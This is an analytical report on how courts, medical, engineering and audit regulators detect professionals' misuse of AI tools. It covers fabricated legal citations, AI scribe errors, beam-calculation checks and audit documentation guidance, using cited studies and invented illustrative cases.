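Charlotin credits the recent fall mainly to better AI models and tools, not penalties. If he is right, misuse could decline even without lawyers fearing fines. He has a stake in such tools, since he has developed an automated citation checker himself.

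A Princeton study gives reason to doubt that newer models always invent fewer cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from a 2023 GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each of which had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court, and the models produced more than 8,000 citations. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court records, and counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the case name didn't match the volume and page.

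The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%. GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%, a statistically significant increase over the GPT-4o version. Newer models also cited more cases per document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous decisions, while later models cited more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

These rates are a minimum, because the test didn't count real cases cited for points they don't support. The study tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.1. The GPT-6 models released since then may do better, so the study doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation for late 2026. But its conclusion that flagged filings were growing steadily no longer fits the quarterly counts.

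Better models also change Moran's calculation. Suppose her brief cites 20 cases and each citation has the same independent chance of being fake. The chance of at least one fake is about 74% with GPT-5.1 and 22% with the best GPT-4o version. For a lawyer who thinks only about money, checking becomes worthwhile if a $5,000 fine follows at least about 16% of briefs containing fakes with GPT-5.1, or 55% with GPT-4o, so a more reliable model requires a more certain penalty. Errors probably cluster, so the real chances of a fake are likely lower, but the comparison should still hold.

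### Automatic citation checks

Moran could also avoid the penalty by having software check the citations. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a free tool that finds the case for a citation, if there is one. Hicks, who writes for the project, explains that a related service lets developers check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations. People can also connect some AI assistants to the archive, so that they look up cases instead of guessing. If a check takes two minutes, skipping it saves almost no time, and even a small fine might be enough to make lawyers do it.

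A lookup shows only that a case exists. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir describes, somebody had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Lookups could therefore reduce the number of invented cases while lawyers remain just as careless about what real cases say. Opponents and judges find misrepresented cases harder to spot than invented ones, so the penalty is also less certain.

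More ambitious software is designed to read the cases. Liu and colleagues inserted errors, including misstatements of law written by AI models, into excerpts from real appeal briefs. They then tested AI agents that could search legal databases. The best, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors but missed nearly half of the wrong page references. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong, so a busy lawyer might soon start ignoring them.

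Demir tested whether models can recognise when none of the answers offered is correct. Each question showed a passage from a court's opinion that cited a case, and asked which of several legal holdings the court had cited the case for. In 1,670 questions, the right holding was missing and the correct answer was "none". Six chatbot-style models, including versions of GPT-6 and Gemini, picked a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. The test used mostly cheap models with little time to reason, so stronger ones may do better. The number of wrong citations halved when an answer was accepted only if a second, specialised model agreed.

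Citation checkers make it harder to tell what penalties achieve. A firm may buy one because it fears sanctions, in which case the penalty and the tool both help reduce fake citations. But if legal databases start to include the checks by default, lawyers who have never heard of a sanction will also file fewer fake citations.

### Comparing courts

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing courts that punish differently but whose lawyers have access to the same models. For example, a study could count fabricated citations in filings from Manasco's district, northern Alabama, in the year before and the year after her order of 23 July 2025. It could then compare any change with the change in neighbouring districts. Better models should affect all the districts alike, so if fabricated citations fell further in hers, the order would be a plausible cause.

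A study of whether penalties deter misuse would have to run the same citation checker over a random sample of filings instead of counting sanctions, because a severe order may prompt judges and opponents to check citations more closely. That would raise the number of sanctions even as misuse fell. The researchers would also need older briefs as a baseline, because Liu and colleagues' agent found citation errors in briefs from before AI models were in use.

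News of a severe order also spreads beyond the district. Law360 reported Manasco's order nationally, and the lawyers she sanctioned had to send it to judges in their other cases. If lawyers in the comparison districts also became more careful, the study would understate the effect. Ten months later, H. Gregory Harp, a lawyer in her own district, received a harsher penalty for invented quotations, but a single case is little evidence about the rate.

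Federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, and some judges only warn a lawyer over a fake citation while others impose a fine or a referral. Researchers could therefore study specific deterrence by comparing the later filings of lawyers assigned to strict and lenient judges, which would show whether harsher penalties prevent repeats. Rodriguez found only 50 relevant federal decisions up to November 2025, which is probably too few, but the cases since then may make such a study possible.

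Courts could also run an experiment in which the online filing system randomly shows lawyers a warning about fines and suspensions, a note that chatbots invent cases with a link to a free citation lookup, or no message. A checker could then compare how often each group's filings cite invented cases. If the note worked as well as the warning, ignorance would be the larger problem, and regulators could reduce misuse more cheaply through training than through suspensions.

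## Do medical regulators hear of AI misuse?

Judges publish their findings about lawyers' AI mistakes, so researchers can at least count the ones that courts notice. Medicine has no equivalent, because a doctor's notes go into a private record that no opponent has a reason to check line by line. Medical regulators have written plenty of guidance on AI but have received very few complaints about it.

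### What the guidance asks of doctors

The main American text is FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which the federation's House of Delegates adopted in April 2024. It gives state boards a common way to apply their existing rules, based on the premise that boards regulate doctors, not tools. A doctor who chooses to use AI is responsible for the result, and boards should apply more scrutiny the closer the tool's job comes to practising medicine.

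The policy asks four main things of doctors:

- *Reasons.* Doctors who follow a tool's advice must be able to explain why, and those who depart from it should document why. Following it without a reason may breach the standard of care even if the patient does well.
- *Disclosure and consent.* Doctors should get the patient's consent before applying a tool to their care, and tell them when and how they use AI.
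- *Data protection.* Doctors should know how a tool secures, uses and shares health information, and be ready to explain this to patients.
- *Checked records.* Doctors may use an AI scribe, software that drafts the note of a consultation, but they must review what it writes. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

The policy doesn't rule out tools whose workings nobody can follow step by step, but a doctor who uses one must offer a reasonable interpretation of its output and explain why acting on it met the standard of care.

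Doctors should also understand a tool's design and training data. That is a lot to ask of a doctor at the clinic with the faulty triage tool, since the clinic's owner bought it. The policy recommends that hospitals and insurers that select AI tools train doctors to use them, share performance reports and review the tools regularly. It also recommends that developers design tools that boards can audit. But medical boards can't enforce these recommendations.

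Regulators elsewhere have also issued guidance. The college that licenses Ontario's doctors replaced advice that covered only AI scribes with a document that also covers intake, triage and clinical decisions (CPSO, 2025). Australia's national regulator has released guidance on safe and ethical use, according to Ahpra's *Annual report highlights workforce growth* (2025). In Alberta, CPSA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers doctors advice but doesn't define a standard of practice, so the province's college would presumably have to discipline a careless doctor under its ordinary standards. *Gebruik AI in de psychologiepraktijk*, from the Dutch psychologists' institute (NIP), treats as an open question how far psychologists remain accountable for work they have partly handed to AI.

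### Doctor or organisation

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the UK. Its guidance makes them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, according to HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers. The GMC also expects doctors to discuss innovative technology with patients, including its uncertainties and the alternatives. An organisation would be responsible instead if, for example, AI shared data improperly through the organisation's electronic patient records.

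HSJ describes considerable grey areas between the two. A government-commissioned review of AI regulation, led by Alastair Denniston, was due to report on them in summer 2026. The triage tool falls into one of these areas, because the doctor decided to follow its ranking but the owner chose the tool and told staff to rely on it. The GMC first considers whether it is the right organisation to deal with a concern, so it could reasonably close a complaint about that doctor and leave the matter to somebody else.

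A California bill, AB 2575, aims to stop employers from retaliating against clinicians who override a decision-support system or rely on one. It would help a doctor who distrusts a triage tool, but not a patient whose doctor no longer questions the tool.

### Eight complaints in a year

HSJ reported the first UK complaint figures in July 2026. The General Medical Council (GMC) received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025, each about a different doctor, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four complaints in 2025 and one in 2026 by the time of the report, and opened a full investigation into one of the five.

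The GMC triaged 13,465 concerns in 2025, of which only about one in 1,700 alleged misuse of AI. *Concerns about fitness to practise* (GMC, 2026) reports that the GMC opened 997 formal investigations that year, or roughly one for every 14 concerns it triaged. The proportion was higher for AI concerns, at two in eight, but with numbers this small, that shows only that the GMC doesn't automatically dismiss AI complaints.

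Far more doctors use AI than these figures might suggest. Pulse Today's *Doctors increasingly using AI and seeing benefits, finds GMC report* reports that 29% of 1,000 UK doctors in a survey commissioned by the GMC had used at least one AI system at work in the previous year. More than half of those used one every week. If the same share of all 410,566 registered doctors used AI, that would be about 119,000 doctors, one in 15,000 of whom drew a complaint about it in 2025.

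If doctors who use AI attract complaints at the same rate as other doctors, they accounted for about 3,900 of the 13,465 concerns. The GMC saw an allegation about AI in only eight concerns. Many of the others must have been unrelated to AI, since concerns often stem from poor communication or pressure on services. The survey dates from early 2025 at the latest, and doctors' use of AI has probably grown since, as it has in the United States.

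### Almost no published discipline

No regulator in the United States, Canada, Australia or the Netherlands is widely known to have disciplined a doctor, psychologist or therapist for using AI in a patient's care. The one reported removal over AI was in the UK and concerned a job interview.

A dietitian applying for a National Health Service post was interviewed by video from Nigeria. According to Political Economist's *Nigerian dietician removed from UK register for using ChatGPT during job interview*, the interviewers noticed long hesitations followed by eloquent answers that she seemed to read from a screen. One of them put the same questions into ChatGPT and got similar answers. Three suspected that she had also cheated on a written case study. Legit.ng's *Nigerian Dietician Loses UK Licence* reports that a tribunal found she had acted dishonestly and struck her off the register.

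The dietitian's case was discovered in much the same way as lawyers' fake citations. Skilled people were examining her answers, had reason to doubt them and could test their suspicion in minutes. The tribunal then penalised dishonesty, which regulators know how to handle, and didn't have to decide how well a professional must check AI's work.

Other AI cases may have gone unrecognised. Boards often describe a disciplinary action in a few lines. An entry in the North Carolina Medical Board's *Adverse Actions Report* (2026), for example, describes a doctor restricted to non-surgical critical care after boards in other states acted on doubts about the doctor's surgical competence. A doctor who signed a careless AI-drafted note might appear in such a list for keeping poor records.

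Some cases never reach a regulator. In *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI* (Baird), an adviser at the Australian medical insurer Avant describes a trainee GP who used an AI scribe for consultation notes and then ChatGPT to polish referral letters that included patients' personal details. Nobody noticed until the trainee put one patient's letter into another patient's record and asked the practice manager how to correct it. The practice investigated, concluded that the trainee had breached confidentiality and considered ending the trainee's job.

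Avant settled the dispute, partly because the practice had announced its ban on AI tools only in the minutes of a meeting. Baird's account doesn't mention a complaint to the regulator. It includes advice to tell the patient whose letter went astray, but not the other patients whose details went into ChatGPT. The outcome may have been fair to a trainee who owned up promptly, but it added nothing to the public record of AI misuse.

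### How a faulty note escapes notice

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, has an irregular heartbeat and was taking a blood thinner to prevent strokes. At an appointment about her knee, she tells Dr Ferris that she stopped taking it in March because it made her bruise. His AI scribe writes that she takes the drug and bruises easily. Ferris reads the note at the end of a long clinic, sees nothing odd and signs it. Mrs Hale has a stroke in June.

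Ferris had the best chance to catch the error. But while a lawyer can look up a suspicious case, this note could be checked only against a conversation that had ended hours earlier. People are also poor at catching plausible mistakes. A paper for the August 2026 meeting of the Medical Board of California (2026) cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. The study concerned diagnosis rather than notes, but it shows that a human check can fail badly.

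Doctors themselves are more confident. In the UK survey, only 1% said they would follow an AI system's recommendation if they disagreed with it. This result is reassuring only about doctors who notice the system's error, and Ferris did not notice his scribe's.

Mrs Hale could have corrected the note if she had read it, but she may not know that software wrote it. California requires clinics to tell patients when they use generative AI to send them clinical information. The Medical Board of California (2026) explains in its newsletter that the rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Even a hurried reading therefore removes the patient's right to be told. The rule probably wouldn't cover Mrs Hale's note anyway, since Ferris wrote it for the record and didn't send it to her.

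Therapy clients have somewhat better protection in a few places. In January 2026 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, reviewed other states' laws. Illinois requires therapists to tell clients and get their consent before using AI to maintain therapy notes or track progress, and a Pennsylvania bill would impose a similar requirement. California legislators were considering a bill to require consent before AI records or transcribes therapy. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Alberta's college, CPSA, tells patients whether their records will show AI use and what to do if they have concerns.

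Without such rules, patients may find out about AI use only by accident. Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust issues* describes a Los Angeles man named Declan, whose therapist accidentally shared his screen during an online session. Declan watched him type Declan's words into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. He would not have seen this if the connection had been better that day. He wondered whether what the therapist did was legal.

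The hospital that treats Mrs Hale is unlikely to find the error either. Its doctors read that she was taking a blood thinner and conclude that the drug failed or that she missed some doses, both ordinary explanations for a stroke. They have no reason to suspect a drafting error in a note about her knee.

If Mrs Hale's daughter complains, she will probably write that Dr Ferris didn't listen. Members of the public raise most of the concerns the GMC receives, and its staff triage them on the information available. They normally collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports only after opening a full investigation. A complaint about one misheard remark may not get that far. Even if it does, the investigator will see a note signed by Ferris. Unless the practice kept the recording or the scribe's first draft, the record won't show whether Ferris or the scribe wrote the sentence.

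A regulator could discipline Ferris for keeping an inaccurate record without ever learning about the scribe, and people who think the existing rules suffice could fairly call that a success. But if the scribe makes the same mistake in other practices, several regulators might each receive a complaint that a doctor didn't listen, with nothing to connect the complaints. The FSMB policy calls for doctors to record how they used a tool's output, so if they followed it closely, the board would at least know which software to ask about.

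### How far US boards have got

In August 2026, Sherman presented a review of the public minutes of 63 American medical boards, including osteopathic boards, which license doctors with a different medical degree. Since 2023, 24 of the boards (38%) had put AI on an agenda. Most of those 24 had got no further than what he calls "awareness". At its February 2026 meeting, for example, the Medical Board of California heard a presentation on AI from a federation official.

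A handful of boards have done more:

- *New Mexico* has a standing AI subcommittee.
- *West Virginia* has set up a temporary committee on AI.
- *Utah* has drawn up a plan with the state's AI office for learning about AI in health care, besides overseeing a trial of AI prescription renewals.
- *North Dakota* has bought an AI tool to help with its own investigations.

Only some of this is relevant to misuse by doctors. North Dakota's tool may help the board close cases faster, but an investigator still has to think to ask whether AI was involved. The federation has built its own software that summarises complaints and flags priorities. Nothing in Sherman's slides suggests that the software looks for signs of AI use, though the federation could presumably add that. In its 2024 policy, the federation hoped that AI would help boards find problems before anyone complained.

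Boards may do more than their minutes show, since staff can train investigators without a public agenda item, or less, since a board may have discussed only its own use of AI. Still, 39 of the 63 boards had not formally discussed the subject in more than three years, during which AI use among physicians more than doubled.

The federation's working group may prompt more boards to act when it reports in April 2027. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation*, it will draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, especially on AI that does clinical work with little or no direct physician supervision. That emphasis follows from disputes such as the one in Utah, but it makes Ferris's scribe, which a doctor does supervise, less central to the group's work. The group will also look at documentation, disclosure and AI built into hospital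 systems, and guidelines on those could make misuse easier to see. Until then, the federation's AI policy is the one its delegates adopted in 2024, which FSMB still lists unrevised alongside newer policies on other subjects.

### Little harm, or little reporting?

There may be few complaints because AI has done patients little harm. The doctors the GMC's researchers interviewed saw AI as an assistive tool, accepted responsibility for their decisions and seemed confident about overruling it. One GP valued a suggestion he disagreed with because it had raised the question. Regulators also set a high threshold for taking action. More than 90% of the GMC's tribunal cases in 2025 involved criminal convictions or misconduct such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct, so a tribunal would seldom see an isolated clinical mistake, whether a doctor or AI made it. Employers are often better placed to deal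 with such mistakes.

But regulators would also see low figures if misuse were common and hard to detect. Declan and the Australian practice both discovered AI use by accident, which suggests that other cases stay hidden, although two stories are too few to estimate how many. The GMC's count also depends on complainants knowing about the AI and mentioning it.

An audit could show whether complaints about AI scribes are rare because the scribes are accurate or because their errors go unreported. Researchers could record a random sample of consultations with the patients' consent, then have reviewers compare the notes with the recordings without knowing which notes an AI scribe had drafted. If the scribes' notes were as accurate as those doctors wrote themselves, the low number of complaints would be reassuring. If they contained more dangerous errors, regulators would know that those errors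 weren't leading to complaints. The audit would have to test several scribes, since a good result for one product wouldn't show that the others were accurate.

Regulators could get a rougher answer sooner by asking about AI in every investigation into records or clinical care. The GMC's 997 investigations in 2025 would have produced a useful number within a year. Some doctors might lie, but lying to a regulator can end a career, as it has for several lawyers. Insurers such as Avant could add their own cases, including those that employers settled privately.

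Researchers could also compare places where patients must be told about AI with places where they needn't be. If therapy clients in Illinois complained about AI much more than those in neighbouring states, some would be blaming AI for problems it didn't cause, so researchers should count only complaints that the regulator upheld. If those were also more common in Illinois, clients elsewhere would be failing to report real misuse because they didn't know AI was being used.

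Complaints may well increase before anyone does this research. *AHPRA gears up for more notifications* (Attwooll, 2026) reports that the Australian regulator expects patients to contest practitioners' decisions more often and lists wider use of AI among the trends affecting its work. Patients may also get better at finding mistakes. According to the California board paper, Copilot and ChatGPT now offer to connect to people's medical records. Mrs Hale could ask one of them to list her medicines, notice the blood thinner she gave up in March on the list, and ring the surgery. If enough patients did this, regulators would receive more complaints even if doctors were no more careless than before.

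## Can engineering boards see AI misuse behind a seal?

A doctor's signature on a note doesn't show whether the doctor or an AI scribe wrote it. Engineers sign their work more formally, by putting a seal, a stamp with their name and licence number, on the drawings, calculations and reports they issue. If a design is wrong, the board knows whom to question. Monica Gilmore, who runs Mississippi's board, made this point in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (April 2026), but asked whether such accountability is enough when engineers use AI for designs and calculations.

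### What the seal certifies

Under an Alabama law reproduced by the law firm Baker Donelson, engineers who sign and seal a document certify that they are competent in its subject and responsible for the work. The Alabama Administrative Code also requires them to have made the technical decisions in the design themselves, as part of responsible charge, the duty to control and supervise the work directly. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* describes an engineer who takes part "from conception to completion", so reviewing finished drawings isn't enough.

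NSPE's definition makes an engineer's duty stricter than a lawyer's. Ms Moran could have met her duty to the court by checking the chatbot's finished brief, but an engineer who only checks a finished design before sealing it breaks the rules, even if the design is sound.

Boards also have an advantage when they investigate. In *Rules of Professional Conduct*, Evans (2026), an official of North Carolina's engineering board, reminds the state's engineers that they have to prove responsible charge themselves. Evans's list of what this involves includes keeping calculations and drawings and being able to answer questions about the decisions behind them. An engineer who can't do this is in trouble, whatever software produced the work.

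### An AI-generated beam calculation

Mr Reyes, a hypothetical structural engineer, has a client who wants to replace a ground-floor wall with a steel beam. The wall supports the bedroom floor and part of the roof. Reyes uploads the house plans to an AI tool, which estimates that each foot of the beam will carry 600 pounds, calculates how strongly the load will bend the beam, and picks a size.

For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the greatest bending moment (the turning effect that bends the beam) is:

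M = wL²/8

Here w is the load per foot and L is the distance between the supports. Over 20 feet, the tool's load of 600 pounds per foot gives 600 × 20² ÷ 8 = 30,000 pound-feet. The arithmetic is correct, but the tool left out the roof, which adds 400 pounds per foot to the floor's 600. With the roof included, the figure is 50,000 pound-feet, two-thirds higher.

Before sealing the calculation, Reyes has to understand which parts of the house rest on the wall and why this formula suits this beam. It is safest to add up the loads himself before he looks at the tool's answer, then repeat the calculation by hand. He should also test the tool on beams whose answers he already knows and see how much its result changes when the inputs do. The formula squares the span, so entering a span 10% too short would understate the bending moment by 19%.

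The engineer's records should show where each load came from, which tool and version he used, his own calculation and anything he changed. If he keeps only the tool's output, the file will look complete even though the roof load is missing.

### Guidance from three regulators

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI in August 2025, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). Idaho's board sent the statement to licence holders in January 2026 and explained in an accompanying letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. North Carolina's board had already approved its own *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). In Canada, PEGNL, the regulator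 for Newfoundland and Labrador, approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May 2026.

| | NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | North Carolina | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advisory; boards should write their own rules or guidelines | Guidance on how to meet the board's binding rules | Ignoring it could lead to discipline |
| Checking | Independent checks before using the output | Engineer must be able to reproduce the output without AI | Tests on problems with known answers, and independent verification |
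| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | All data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and checks | Tool and version, its role, sources and checks |
| Telling the client | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required if AI materially influences the work |

North Carolina's test is easy to apply to Reyes, who could size a beam without AI, but harder to apply to an engineer using a tool that compares thousands of building frames and picks the lightest. That engineer could confirm that the chosen frame is safe but might never have found it alone, and the guidelines don't make clear whether confirming it is enough. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator accepts that engineers can't inspect the inner workings of most chatbots. It expects them to look into the supplier's reputation and the tool's known limits, and to review the output more closely. This is more practical, but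 a disciplinary committee would have to decide how close the review should have been.

The regulators also differ on how much engineers should write down. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an association of American engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. They generally didn't want engineers to document every exchange with an AI tool, but did want a record of the engineer's judgement. In Reyes's file, one line stating that the roof rests on the wall would be more useful than a long list of prompts. But North Carolina's fuller record would better help an investigator work out how the mistake happened.

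Public infrastructure owners in the same interviews cared little whether engineers used AI, as long as the work was right. Disclosure may matter more to boards, which could use it to look for the same error in other engineers' work. But an engineer who hasn't checked the AI's output may be the least likely to disclose using it.

### One engineer, two AI tools

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review advises engineers but can't discipline them. Its opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* considers "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor usually reviewed A's reports but has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, as well as designs for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the site.

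Engineer A uses AI to draft the report, then checks the main facts against journal articles and searches online for copied phrases. For the designs, A uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool and gives the results only a cursory review. A doesn't tell the client about either tool. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people wrote it. But the client notices that the designs have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

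The ethics board answered three questions:

1. *Was it ethical to use AI for the report?* Partly. Engineer A was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but gave the client's private information to the AI tool without permission and left out technical citations.
2. *Was it ethical to use AI for the designs?* Using the tool was acceptable in itself. Sealing the designs after so little review was not, because A had failed to maintain responsible charge.
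3. *Did Engineer A have to tell the client?* No, unless the contract required it, though the board encourages disclosure when AI plays a large part.

The first two answers differ mainly because Engineer A checked the report but barely checked the designs. They also differ because AI helped A write up an analysis in a field A knew well, but in the designs AI chose the layouts and technical specifications, which are engineering decisions.

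The opinion has some weak points. The ethics board equated using an open-source tool with making the client's information public, but an engineer can run open-source software on a private computer. The board also concluded in its discussion that AI shaped the work enough to warrant telling the client, yet its final answer was that A had no duty to do so.

The ethics board also accepted a review of an AI-written report after quoting NSPE's rule that reviewing finished documents isn't responsible charge. In *Artificial intelligence and the engineer*, Zana Raybon, who runs Florida's engineering board, raises the same difficulty by asking whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" an algorithm's work. The ethics board's best answer is to compare the AI to an intern. The engineer should set the limits of the problem in advance, challenge the results and accept them only after understanding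 them. Reyes could meet that standard by giving the tool the loads instead of letting it find them.

### Why no cases have come to light

No case of an engineering board disciplining a licence holder over AI-assisted work has become widely known. In June 2026 Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, asked in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* where regulators should look for precedent, and cited no disciplinary case. She wants investigators to ask whether AI was the right tool and whether it was properly used and supervised, not just whether the engineer used it.

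Low use of AI is unlikely to be the reason. Idaho's board described a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses. Engineers may be using these tools carefully, but boards would have trouble telling if they weren't.

The officials who review building plans check whether a design meets the building code, not how the engineer produced it. If one of them noticed the missing roof load, they would probably return the plans to Reyes for correction. In North Carolina, inspections departments brought only 5% of engineering cases, according to Evans. Members of the public brought 47% and other engineers 21%, while the board started fewer than one in ten. The board licenses roughly 34,000 individual engineers. It had 164 cases in fiscal year 2025, including surveying cases, and about 48 of them concerned individual engineers.

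A homeowner can't check a beam calculation and may not find out about the mistake for years. Designs include a safety margin, so Reyes's beam could hold until an unusually heavy snowfall. Investigators would then find a beam that was too small, a mistake engineers also made long before AI. Unless Reyes had kept good records, the investigators might never learn that he had used AI.

Some boards may not be allowed to follow up if they suspect AI. Clinton Campbell, another member of Arizona's board, explained in NCEES's newsletter that some jurisdictions now limit boards to the allegations in the complaint, even if an investigation uncovers other problems. If Reyes's client complained only that the drawings were late, a board under such a law might have to ignore an unchecked AI calculation.

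### Stolen seals

Boards hear much more about people who forge seals. Evans describes a national rise in cases involving freelance websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where unlicensed people pose as engineers and deliver plans under a real engineer's name and licence number.

In *Stamping Out Engineering Fraud*, Carman (2026) describes how someone forged a colleague's seal. The forger took the colleague's name and licence number from the state board's website, made a digital stamp and added a signature that looked nothing like the real one. The contractor who had hired the forger later couldn't reach him, so he searched for the name online and called the real engineer, who had never heard of the project. The forger's account was gone by the time the board investigated. Another online seller charges $100 to stamp up to five pages.

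AI could make this fraud easier because a forger no longer needs an existing set of plans to copy. Washington state's board, BRPELS, warns in *Low Cost Engineering Plans* that AI may have created some of the fake plans. Evans reports that people have used AI to create fraudulent documents, but neither source gives numbers.

Practice acts prohibit this conduct, but boards can do little about a forger abroad, who has no licence to revoke. According to OSBEELS's *Protect the Public & Be Aware*, when Oregon's board does identify a forger, the person is typically in another country. The board passes these cases to the state's Department of Justice. Maryland's board traced one forger to Bangladesh and found another in Ukraine, according to its *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers*.

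Boards can pursue a local forger more easily. ENR's *Florida Board* describes a man who forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times. Someone noticed irregularities in inspection reports and complained about the father, who had died in 2018. Florida's board then took the case to an administrative law judge.

Most states already require digital signatures that outsiders can verify, but Carman found that building departments often accept plans without them. One told applicants not to use digital signatures because they interfered with how it processed files. Carman thinks the complexity of the system is a bigger obstacle than its cost, though firms in Florida, where authorities enforce the requirement, have managed to comply.

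Better signatures would make it harder to steal a seal, but they wouldn't expose Reyes's mistake, because he would sign the faulty calculation with his own valid signature. Many forgeries come to light when someone calls the engineer named on the plans, but that wouldn't expose the mistake either, because Reyes would confirm that the work was his.

### Engineers who need no licence

State legislatures decide who needs an engineering licence and whether a licensing board exists. Alaska's board came within days of closing in June 2026 after the governor vetoed a bill to keep it open. Legislators overrode the veto the next day by 45 votes to 15, according to NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026).

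Most engineers in American industry never need a licence. States generally require one for people who offer engineering services to the public, and many exempt those who work on their own employer's products, a rule known as the industrial exemption. Software developers seldom need one either. Elizabeth Beckett Johnston, NCEES's 2025–26 president, said in her inaugural speech that her father was an engineer who never obtained a licence. He worked in welding, for which NCEES had no exam at the time.

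The people who built Reyes's AI tool therefore probably have no engineering license for a board to revoke. Making them correct the tool would take a different kind of law, such as one that required AI builders to be licensed.

Some engineering regulators can at least hold the engineer's employer responsible. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator licenses firms as well as individuals, and its guideline requires firms to approve tools, train staff and regularly audit their AI systems. If Reyes worked there and his firm had told him to use the tool without testing it, the regulator could pursue the firm too.

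## Does inspection help accounting regulators find AI misuse?

Audit regulators routinely inspect auditors' files, whereas engineering boards seldom look at an engineer's files unless somebody complains. When an accounting firm audits a company, it gives an opinion on whether the company's accounts are fair, and it must keep a file showing how it reached that opinion. Inspectors read a selection of these files each year, so in principle they could catch an auditor's overreliance on an AI tool before any investor lost money.

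### Who inspects whom

| Body | Who answers to it | How it finds problems |
|---|---|---|
| US state boards of accountancy | Certified public accountants and their firms | Mostly complaints; most boards also require firms that do audits to have another firm review a sample of their work, usually every three years |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), United States | Firms that audit companies listed in the US | Inspections, every year for firms with 100 or more such clients and at least every three years for the rest |
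| Financial Reporting Council (FRC), United Kingdom | Firms that audit UK-listed companies, banks and some insurers | Inspections, and regular contact with a dedicated supervisor |
| Professional institutes, such as ICAEW in England and Wales | Their members, and firms that audit other UK companies | Complaints, and inspections of audits |

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron. It can fine auditors, bar them from auditing listed companies and revoke a firm's registration, but only a state board can take away an accountant's licence.

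Inspectors see only part of what accountants do. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) provides a different check on tax work by examining some returns. Treasury rules known as Circular 230 require IRS staff to report suspected misconduct by the accountants and lawyers who represent taxpayers. The rules predate generative AI, but their duties of competence and diligence also apply to a tax memo that a chatbot drafted.

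The international ethics code for accountants, which many national institutes adopt or adapt, has explicitly covered technology since a 2023 revision. Accountants who intend to use a tool's output must decide whether it suits the purpose. They should consider whether anyone has tested the tool and whether they can understand and explain it.

### What an auditor should record

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives a worked example in which a firm auditing a listed retailer looks for fraud in the retailer's journals, the entries that record transactions in a company's accounts. Auditors traditionally filter journals by fixed rules, such as picking out those posted at odd times. This firm adds an AI model that scores how unusual each journal is compared with the others. It keeps the fixed rules because the model could miss a suspicious type of entry that the retailer makes often.

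The audit team confirms that the data is complete and accurate, runs the tool and investigates the journals the tool flags. Some have values that are unusual for journals with that description posted at that time, but the values turn out to be correct. Stopping there would be careless, because the unflagged journals with the same description could be the unusual ones. The team checks those too and finds that the company had recorded the wrong description, although the transactions were genuine. It then documents why it believes the problem is not more widespread.

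For a tool like this, the FRC expects the audit file to cover:

- what the tool does, why the team used it and, usually, which version
- any settings the team changed, and the data or prompts it entered
- why the tool suited this audit, and how the team made sure the data was complete and accurate
- evidence that the firm had approved the tool
- how the team used the results

The firm can keep details of the tool's development, testing and training materials centrally. None of this is compulsory, because inspectors still judge firms against the auditing standards. But an inspector could use such a file to see whether the team had thought about the tool's results, which nobody could tell from Dr Ferris's signature on his AI scribe's note.

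The FRC expects much less documentation for tools that don't carry out audit procedures, such as chatbots that answer questions about the firm's methods and software that drafts working papers. The audit team may not have to mention these tools if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit opinion without knowing about them. An AI-drafted working paper containing an invented fact might therefore not show where the fact came from.

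In March 2026 the FRC published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it calls the first guidance on the subject from any audit regulator. The guidance separates the risk of a faulty output from the risk that an auditor misuses a sound one. For example, a tool might search a contract for leases and summarise only the relevant sections, and the auditor might mistake the result for a summary of the whole contract. The guidance also warns that a firm's own methods may allow uses of AI that break auditing standards.

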